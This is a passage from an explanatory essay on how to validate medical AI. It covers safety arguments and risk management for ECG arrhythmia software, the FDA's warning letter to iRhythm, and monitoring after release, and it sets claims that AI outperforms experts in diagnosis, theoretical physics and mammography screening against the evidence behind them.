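- **Sub-claim:** The software selects VT in at least 98.6% of the patients who have it.
- **Evidence:** Its results on recordings that a committee of cardiologists labelled.
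- **Assumption:** The committee found all the VT in those recordings.

In the argument tree, agreement with cardiologists is evidence for one sub-claim. If a later study shows that the committee missed some ventricular tachycardia (VT), readers can see from the tree which claims this weakens.

### Risk management under ISO 14971

A manufacturer usually identifies the hazards in such a tree by following the process in ISO 14971. It describes the intended use, lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm from each, and compares the resulting risks with its own criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls, estimates the remaining risk and checks whether the controls have created new hazards. After release, it keeps collecting information and revises the analysis.

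The standard ranks design changes that ensure the hazard cannot arise first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings and training last. A patch service that sends every unreadable hour of recording to a technician therefore has a stronger control than one that prints "recording may contain gaps" in a leaflet.

In an invented example, seven in 1,000 patients have ventricular tachycardia, the software misses 2% of them, nobody else looks at the recording, and one in 20 of the missed patients comes to serious harm before a doctor finds the arrhythmia. The risk of serious harm is 0.007 × 0.02 × 0.05, or seven patients in a million. A study of agreement with cardiologists would supply only the 2% miss rate. The one in 20 is the hardest figure to obtain, because nobody follows up patients whose arrhythmia was missed.

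### AMLAS and the hidden test set

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) argues that the NHS's safety standards are hard to apply to AI because identical inputs can produce different outputs. This is a minor problem for most ECG networks, which produce the same output for the same recording until someone updates them. Listing in advance the recordings on which a network will fail is harder, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

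*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at the University of York for building a safety argument for a machine learning component. The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, preparing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument.

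The first two stages turn a risk to patients into something a test can measure. Suppose a hospital decides that no more than one patient in 10,000 should have VT that the software fails to select. If seven in 1,000 of its patients have VT, the software may miss at most 1.4% of them, so it must select at least 98.6%, the figure given above. To show this with the usual statistical confidence, the developer would need to test the software on about 210 patients with VT without a miss. Hawkins and colleagues also want requirements for robustness, which for a patch would cover conditions such as loose electrodes and exercise.

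Developers then need three separate datasets. They train and tune the model on the first and test candidate models on the second. The people who collect the third, the verification data, try to find realistic ways to make the model fail. Developers may not see this data, because they could otherwise fix the model's errors on those particular recordings without fixing the general weakness. For ECG software, the verification data might include AF with wide QRS complexes, VT during a jog and complete AV block with a nearly normal heart rate.

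By that standard, most ECG test sets are too easy. The Stanford researchers kept test patients out of the training data, but they selected recordings to cover each rhythm, not to make the network fail. The public MIT-BIH database cannot serve as verification data.

The guidance also requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement. Where errors could do more harm, it recommends more independence between developers and testers, such as having a different team or organisation run the tests.

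The way specialists settle disagreements over labels can also affect whether a model meets an error limit. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against three specialists' adjudicated labels instead of their majority vote. With the same reduction, a model with a 10% error rate by majority vote would have a 7% rate after adjudication, which would bring it under an 8% limit.

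AMLAS takes the limit on acceptable risk as an input and assumes that someone has set the hospital-level requirements correctly. It also concentrates on the machine-learning component, and *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that arguments of this kind do not fully address how clinicians interact with the software. The paperwork is also considerable. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, with 34 pieces of safety evidence.

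### A published case from a British hospital

Published safety cases for medical AI are still rare. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applied AMLAS to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Jia and colleagues covered the Paige Prostate Suite, a product already used in hospitals, which looks for cancer in images of prostate biopsies and grades it.

They mapped the route of a biopsy slide from the laboratory to the pathologist's report. At each step they asked what would happen if the software's output were missing, unrequested, late or wrong. They identified eight hazards, including a missed cancer, a correct alarm that points to healthy tissue, and a delayed result.

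Some of the causes lay outside the software. The hospital removes patients' identities before it sends slides to Paige, so it has to match each result to the right patient afterwards. A mismatch could attach one man's result to another man's record, however accurate the network is. The hospital's IT staff added a unique link for each patient to prevent this. Testing the network on labelled slides would not have revealed the hazard, because it came from how this hospital had connected its systems.

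When software and a pathologist assign different tumour grades, Jia and colleagues call the result "discrepant" rather than "wrong", because several grades may be reasonable for the same slide. A safety argument for ECG software could treat disputed rhythms the same way.

The case has gaps. The team rated a missed cancer as unlikely but potentially fatal. Its risk table classes that combination as a "moderate" risk, which the same scheme describes as one where only non-serious injury is possible. Verbal scales make such contradictions easy to overlook. The team also had too little operational data to calculate how often each hazard occurs. It marked the tips of the published tree, where the evidence belongs, as "to be developed" because the evidence was to come from the wider evaluation and the local safety teams. The paper is a good model of how to structure a safety argument, but it provides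 much weaker evidence that this software is safe.

### Software that alone selects what the physician sees

Suppose a patch service replaces its technicians with software that scans each two-week recording and sends selected stretches to a physician, who sees nothing else. Johnson and colleagues proposed something close to this for DeepRhythmAI. The table lists the main hazards.

| Hazard | What agreement with cardiologists contributes | Other evidence needed |
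|---|---|---|
| The software misses a dangerous rhythm | Sensitivity for each rhythm, if the labels are right and there are enough cases | Expert reading of complete recordings, including ones with nothing selected; comparison with implanted devices where patients have them |
| False alarms flood the physician | The share of selected stretches that cardiologists reject | Alarms per patient on unselected recordings; whether busy physicians still find the real episodes among them |
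| The software treats unreadable signal as normal | How often it recognises stretches that cardiologists call unreadable | Unreadable hours per patient in ordinary wear; a check that the report states them |
| The result arrives late | Nothing | Timed tests from the patch to the physician, including lost connections and incomplete paperwork |
| The physician relies on the software too much | Nothing directly, and a high score may encourage it | Trials with physicians, including cases where the software is wrong |
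| An update changes performance | A warning, if scores fall on a hidden test set | A comparison of old and new versions on current recordings; a way to go back to the old version |

In the prostate case, pathologists can find a cancer that the software missed, because they have the whole slide in front of them and must click a button to see the software's answer. The physician in this example can correct a false alarm but not an omission, so the safety argument cannot list "physician makes the final decision" as a control for missed rhythms. It could list a rule that a technician reads the full recording whenever the patient fainted and the software selected nothing.

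Unreadable signal needs its own risk control. If 40 of a recording's 336 hours are unreadable, the software should report "no VT found in 296 hours" rather than "no VT found". This takes almost no extra work and helps the physician judge when to repeat the test.

Expert agreement is most useful as evidence about false alarms, because cardiologists can review every stretch of ECG that the software selected. It provides no evidence about late delivery, because the panel labels stored recordings that have already arrived.

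### The iRhythm warning letter

In May 2023, the US regulator sent iRhythm a warning letter about hazards of this kind (FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023)). The letter concerned the Zio AT, a patch that transmits possible arrhythmias to a monitoring centre while the patient wears it. A full report follows the wear period.

The device could transmit only 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected ones. Once it reached the limit, it stopped transmitting the patient's data for review. FDA wrote that the labelling did not tell physicians about the limit, although a small alert appeared on reports when a device was near or at the limit. Complaints dated back to at least 2019. According to FDA, they revealed two deaths, as well as significant arrhythmias that physicians were not told about. FDA's letter does not state that the limit caused either death.

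FDA described a second problem, which iRhythm had known about since 2017. If a patient's registration was incomplete, the system collected the ECG but nobody could read it. Inspectors confirmed 39 examples. FDA's earlier inspection notes describe reports held back while billing or insurance information was missing.

iRhythm replied that the transmission limit was a design limitation and not a fault, and that it notified healthcare providers as a patch approached the limit and offered a replacement. It said that billing rules for Medicare, the US public insurance programme, required the registration information. It also opened internal investigations and, in September 2022, began a recall to tell doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete. FDA found parts of these replies inadequate and others too thin to judge. MedTech Dive reported in October 2024 that FDA had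 since cleared earlier design changes and that the device had stayed on the US market.

Both problems would have remained even if the classifier had matched cardiologists on every recording. In a transmitting system, the physician learns of an episode in time only if every step works. Suppose the signal is readable for 98% of dangerous episodes, the device transmits 97% of those, the software recognises 99% of those transmitted, and the physician acts on 95% of those recognised. All four steps would then succeed for about 89% of dangerous episodes. Perfecting the classifier would raise that figure by about one percentage point, while perfecting transmission would raise it by nearly three.

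The steps can also interact. In any system with a cap of 500 automatic transmissions, software that raises 50 false alarms a day uses up the allowance in ten days and leaves the last four days of a two-week recording uncovered. The false alarms then cause missed rhythms. (The letter does not discuss how many of the Zio AT's transmissions were false alarms.)

FDA also criticised iRhythm's risk estimates. For the registration problem, it found that the company had miscalculated the probability of injury and rated the risk "low", when the correct probability would have made it "medium" under the company's own procedure. A company can follow the steps of risk management and still get the wrong answer, which is a reason to have outsiders check its calculations.

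### How good is good enough

Someone still has to decide how many missed rhythms are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing the limit on an existing system's performance, established safety standards or the judgement of experts and users. For ECG software, the choice is between matching current practice, beating it and meeting an absolute limit.

Matching current practice is the simplest standard to justify. If patients are no worse off, the service can be faster or cheaper, and clinics that cannot hire technicians can offer monitoring. But current practice may be poor. In the DeepRhythmAI study, technicians missed more than a third of the patients with VT, so software could match them and miss just as many. Software that misses no more cases in total can also be worse for patients, for example if it misses ten fewer cases of AF but five more of complete AV block.

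The best reason to require software to be more accurate than technicians, rather than equally accurate, is that it repeats its mistakes in every clinic that uses it. A technician who misreads one kind of VT endangers only their own patients. Technicians may also notice problems nobody asked them to look for, such as a failing pacemaker, and replacing them with software loses this benefit. However, requiring greater accuracy would exclude software that is as accurate as technicians and delivers results a week earlier.

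An absolute limit stays the same even when current practice is bad or gets worse. It suits rhythms that can kill within hours, because a missed episode is just as dangerous when other clinics miss more of them. However, a strict limit can keep a worse option in use. DeepRhythmAI missed 3.2 critical diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so it would have failed a limit of one per 1,000, and patients would have been left with technicians who missed 44.3.

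The most defensible rule for software that works alone combines two of these. For tasks that technicians already perform, the software should at least match them on each dangerous rhythm separately, in a test with enough cases to show that it does. Some software failures, such as a cap on transmissions, have no equivalent among technicians, so the hospital needs to set absolute limits for them. It might require, for example, that 999 of every 1,000 urgent findings reach a physician within an hour.

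### Monitoring after release and software updates

Physicians who see only the stretches of a recording that the software selects will notice its false alarms but not its misses. A hospital that counts only their complaints and corrections would therefore overlook the misses. To find them, it needs experts to read a random sample of complete recordings, including those from which the software selected nothing.

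One hospital can learn little this way. Suppose the software misses a critical arrhythmia in three of every 1,000 patients, and experts reread 200 complete recordings a year. They would find 0.6 misses a year on average. If an update tripled the miss rate, they would find about two, but they would also find two or more in about one year in eight if the rate had not changed. Twenty hospitals that pooled their samples would expect 12 misses a year before the update and 36 after it, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain. The manufacturer is usually best placed to organise the pooling.

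Some checks take less work than reviewing a sample of full recordings and can give earlier warning of problems. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether incoming recordings still resemble the training data, which could reveal a new electrode or an older group of patients. Jia and colleagues propose logging each disagreement between clinician and software, with the clinician's reason. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has explored automatic monitoring of this kind, and its *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes a pilot of a service that monitors other companies' AI devices for changes in performance. None of these checks replaces the sample of full recordings, because software can miss VT on ECG signals that look entirely ordinary.

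Updates also need a check before release. In September 2019, iRhythm adjusted a Zio AT algorithm, and it later told FDA that no change would significantly affect any clinical outcome. FDA replied that such a change could lead to missed or incorrect detections, and that the company needed clinical data and a new clearance. The disagreement was about evidence, and FDA's letter does not show that the new version performed worse.

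A manufacturer can compare two versions with relatively little of cardiologists' time by running the new one silently alongside the old. Suppose the versions select different stretches in 300 of 10,000 recordings. Cardiologists read those stretches without knowing which version chose them, and find 30 real arrhythmias that only the new version caught and 12 that only the old one caught, so the new version misses 18 fewer. Arrhythmias that both versions missed remain unknown, but they don't affect this difference because they add equally to both totals. Rereading only the disagreements inflates the software's score when it is compared with a panel, but it is a sound way to measure the difference between two versions, provided the cardiologists read the disputed stretches correctly.

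Regulators increasingly let manufacturers agree a plan for some updates in advance, but it is unsettled how much such a plan can cover. NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* asks whether one could cover replacing the language model inside a summarising tool with a newer one. The equivalent for an ECG product would be replacing its network with a newly trained one. A safety argument should treat the new network as a new component and no longer count the old network's test results.

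### The cost of waiting for evidence

All this takes time, and the delay can harm patients. If software prevents 41 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients, as DeepRhythmAI's results suggest, a service with 10,000 patients a year would miss about 410 more diagnoses for each year it waited. Safety engineers seldom count these patients, because hospitals don't file incident reports about software they didn't use.

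British respondents to a recent consultation called for proportionate rules and less duplication between regulators, according to Patient Safety Learning's June 2026 account of findings from a national commission on healthcare AI. But they also wanted stronger clinical evidence and more surveillance after release.

The objection partly assumes what the evidence is meant to establish. The figure of 41 comes from comparing whole recordings with technicians' reports, so a developer who has only an F1 score on short excerpts does not know whether waiting would mean 410 missed diagnoses or prevent harm. Some checks are also quick, and a few days of testing with unregistered patients and heavy transmission could expose problems like those in the iRhythm letter.

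But the objection holds for rare misses. Very few developers can monitor 30,000 people before release to find 210 with VT, and a hospital that insisted on it might wait years.

A staged release avoids most of the dilemma. The service first keeps its technicians and sends the physician anything that either they or the software select. Patients benefit immediately when the software finds arrhythmias that the technicians miss, and the technicians' extra findings show what the software misses. Once enough recordings have accumulated, the service can stop the technicians' reading for low-risk patients and later, if the results hold, for others. Until then, the service has to keep paying technicians for some months, and physicians have to review extra false alarms. A clinic with no technicians cannot do this, but its patients would otherwise have no monitoring, so it can reasonably accept software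 on weaker evidence, as long as the physician knows how much of the recording nobody has checked.

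## The same questions asked of other AI systems said to outperform experts

Developers also claim that AI outperforms experts at tasks other than ECG reading. Three results from 2026 concern medical diagnosis, theoretical physics and breast cancer screening. The ECG studies suggest five questions about each: who decided the right answers, which people the system was compared with, how the researchers chose the cases, which errors matter most and whether anyone tested the system in use.

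### MAI-DxO and the journal's hardest cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO prompts a language model to act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft's researchers published their results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

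The journal's cases come from hospital conferences, where a doctor reasons through a real patient's illness before hearing the final diagnosis. That diagnosis usually rests on a biopsy, another laboratory test or an autopsy, so it is more reliable than a committee's reading of a disputed ECG. The emergency cases came from a large database of admissions (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). Hospital databases normally record what the treating doctors concluded, so those diagnoses may be closer to a cardiologist's label.

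Someone also has to decide whether "bacterial endocarditis" matches a reference answer that names the bacterium. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which a language model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as correct. MAI-DxO ran on the same model, OpenAI's o3, so the grader might have favoured answers that resembled its own. Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they found it too strict. Biased grading therefore cannot explain much of MAI-DxO's lead.

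Another language model, which had the full case file, supplied the patient's answers and test results. If someone ordered a test that the real doctors had never run, it generated a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis. But generated results that fit the rest of the case are probably misleading less often than real ones. This may have raised everyone's scores, including the physicians'.

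The physicians' working conditions made a large difference. In the earlier version, 21 generalists could not use search engines, because the cases are online. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. In the Science results, access to references cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. The lead is still very large, but it is over individual physicians, and the study included no teams of specialists. Nori and colleagues point out that a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist. As with EchoNext, part of the lead comes from giving doctors a task they would not normally finish that way.

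None of the journal's patients were healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about vague symptoms and 20 of them have a serious disease. A system that identifies the disease in 83% of those 20, and wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5% of the others, would make about 17 correct diagnoses of serious disease and 49 false ones. The emergency cases are more ordinary than the journal's, and MAI-DxO's lead on them was smaller, at 33 points.

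The headline accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. The grading scale separates a partly correct diagnosis from one that would probably lead to harmful care, but the headline accuracy counts both as wrong.

So far, MAI-DxO has diagnosed only simulated patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Unless the researchers also find out what each patient had, they will again be measuring only agreement with physicians.

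### TheoPhysEval and answers that anyone can recompute

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Most extend a known calculation, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and the ability to write code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

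The researchers asked for numerical answers so that they wouldn't need a grader. When the natural answer was a formula, they gave values for its variables and asked for the result.

At first they marked Astra wrong on several more problems. They then checked with the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answer was right every time. Like Hannun and colleagues' review of VT, this review started from the model's apparent errors, which can inflate a score. The risk is smaller here than with ECGs, where a cardiologist who re-reads a faint P wave only adds another opinion. An expert can go through a derivation line by line until they find the wrong sign, and anyone who doubts the correction can do the same.

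Comparing two experts' answers is also more likely to reveal mistakes when the answers are numbers rather than yes or no. Two readers who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question about an ECG have given the same answer, but two physicists who make separate mistakes will almost never arrive at the same wrong number to several digits. They might if both relied on the same faulty formula in a published paper. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so their solutions were not always independent of AI.

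A few of the physics answers were less clear-cut. Two problems didn't specify a convention, and Chandra and colleagues adjusted the grading key to accept the choices they saw. Astra failed only one problem, which gives a curve and asks for the equation that produced it. No other model solved it either, and the researchers acknowledge that the solution involves some wordplay. An ECG reader also has to work back from a curve to its cause. Most of the physics problems go from stated assumptions to a result, which is easier to check.

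No physicists took the test, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 98%. Chandra and colleagues write that some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers" at concrete calculations. Their best evidence is the errors in the experts' solutions and the range of topics, which is so wide that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. If four of the original solutions had been wrong, the experts would have scored 92% on their own problems. But they were writing questions rather than taking an exam, and may have checked their work less carefully than they would for publication.

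The sample is also small, so with one failure in 50, the true failure rate on problems like these could be as high as 9%. Each model attempted each problem once per setting, and a second attempt can give a different result. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 failed one problem with web access because it repeatedly ran out of room for its output, but solved the same problem without web access.

Every failure counts equally in the score, although some are much easier to notice. Without web access, Astra missed three more problems and wrongly declared two of those impossible, which a physicist would probably look into. In another case, Opus took its starting values from a related paper instead of from the question. This kind of error produces an ordinary-looking number that a busy user might well accept.

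The test covers only the stage of research at which someone has already posed a precise question. Chandra and colleagues think people are still needed to choose the questions, but they base this on experience, not measurements.

### The Swedish trial and cancers found between screenings

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested software in routine use. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women in Sweden's national programme to AI-supported reading or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

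In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists had access to the software's findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim check on the first 80,033 women found that cancer detection had not fallen and that the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

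Gommers and colleagues published the final analysis in The Lancet in January 2026. It added data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, often because the woman has noticed a lump. The interval cancer rates in the table are calculated from the other figures.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
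| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | about 1.6 | about 1.8 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading in the AI group.

Interval cancers reveal misses because they count even if nobody spots them on the mammogram, whereas a panel that re-reads old mammograms can find only what its members can see. A tumour that both the software and the radiologists overlook will often cause symptoms later, and is then counted as a miss. The DeepRhythmAI study had no equivalent check, so an arrhythmia was counted as absent if the software and the technician both overlooked it.

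*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows how much a result can depend on which cancers are counted. The newer version of a commercial program gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. Researchers who counted only the cancers found at screening would have reported a clear improvement, even though there was none for interval cancers.

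Some interval cancers were invisible at screening or had not yet started to grow, so they are not all reading errors. Randomization should make such cancers about equally common in both groups, so they should have little effect on the comparison.

Whether AI outperforms experts also depends on which human readings it is compared with. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, used biopsy-proven cancer or two cancer-free years as its reference standard. The first radiologist to read a mammogram had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and double reading reached 73.9%. Software with a sensitivity of 70% could therefore be said to "outperform radiologists" and still miss more cancers than the existing double-reading service. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast imaging specialists, reports that AI beat radiologists in studies that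 had them read a test set, but performed about as well as radiologists in studies that used their original readings of consecutive screening patients.

MASAI's increase in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have surfaced later, when treatment is harder, and others might never have harmed the woman, but detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Sensitivity would have reached about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer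 women die.

The 12% reduction in interval cancers, a little over 80 cancers against a little over 90, was not statistically significant. Confirming a difference of that size would take a trial of roughly a million women. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, a useful result when it saves nearly half the radiologists' reading. It does not show that the software reads mammograms better than radiologists do, since radiologists read every mammogram in both groups.

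### How the three compare with the Stanford ECG study

| Question | Stanford ECG network | MAI-DxO | TheoPhysEval | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the answers? | Committees of three cardiologists | Doctors who treated the real patients | The experts who wrote the problems, with corrections | Doctors who diagnosed cancer, at screening or later |
| Who was the human comparison? | Cardiologists reading alone | Generalists working alone | Nobody | Two radiologists, as in normal practice |
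| How did researchers choose cases? | Short excerpts, enriched for rare rhythms | Very hard published cases, plus emergency cases | Research problems with a checkable answer | Women who came for screening |
| Which error matters most? | A missed dangerous rhythm | A diagnosis that leads to harmful care | A plausible wrong number | A missed cancer that needed early treatment |
| Did anyone test it in use? | No | Not yet | No | Yes, in a randomized trial |

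The systems differ most in how researchers can settle a disagreement between the AI and an expert. Physicists can redo the calculation, mammography researchers can wait to see whether cancer appears, and researchers testing MAI-DxO can look up the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. When the disagreement is about a rhythm on an old patch recording, researchers usually have no further evidence to check.

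A larger lead over experts does not necessarily show more about patients. MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over physicians with references comes from simulated cases with no healthy patients. The Swedish trial, the only one of the three that followed real patients, measured a difference of about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

### Which ECG practices carry over

Several practices from ECG validation apply to almost any AI evaluation. Researchers should keep the experts' original answers to show how often the answer key was wrong. They should test people under normal working conditions, or at least report how much the conditions affect the results, as the Science study did for reference materials. They should also include ordinary cases, some with nothing to find. When several experts answer each question, researchers can report scores separately by how much the experts agreed, as Elangovan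 and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

Other ECG methods, such as kappa and the bounds on superhuman accuracy, depend on several readers choosing from a short list of labels, so they don't fit a physics problem with one expert solution. Repeating the calculation is also a better way to check the answer than asking a committee.

Tests of general-purpose language models need two precautions that matter less for ECG networks. The first is to run each question several times, because a language model, unlike most ECG networks, can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The second is to check whether the answers were in the training data. Keeping test patients out of the training set is enough for an ECG network trained from scratch, but not for a language model tested on published cases. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models'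 training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems but have since released them, so a high score from a later model will be harder to interpret.

Waiting for missed cases to surface works only when they eventually do. An overlooked tumour often causes a lump within two years, but a wrong number in a physics paper can go unnoticed for decades. When errors can stay hidden that long, someone has to recheck a random sample of the answers, including those on which the model and the expert agreed.
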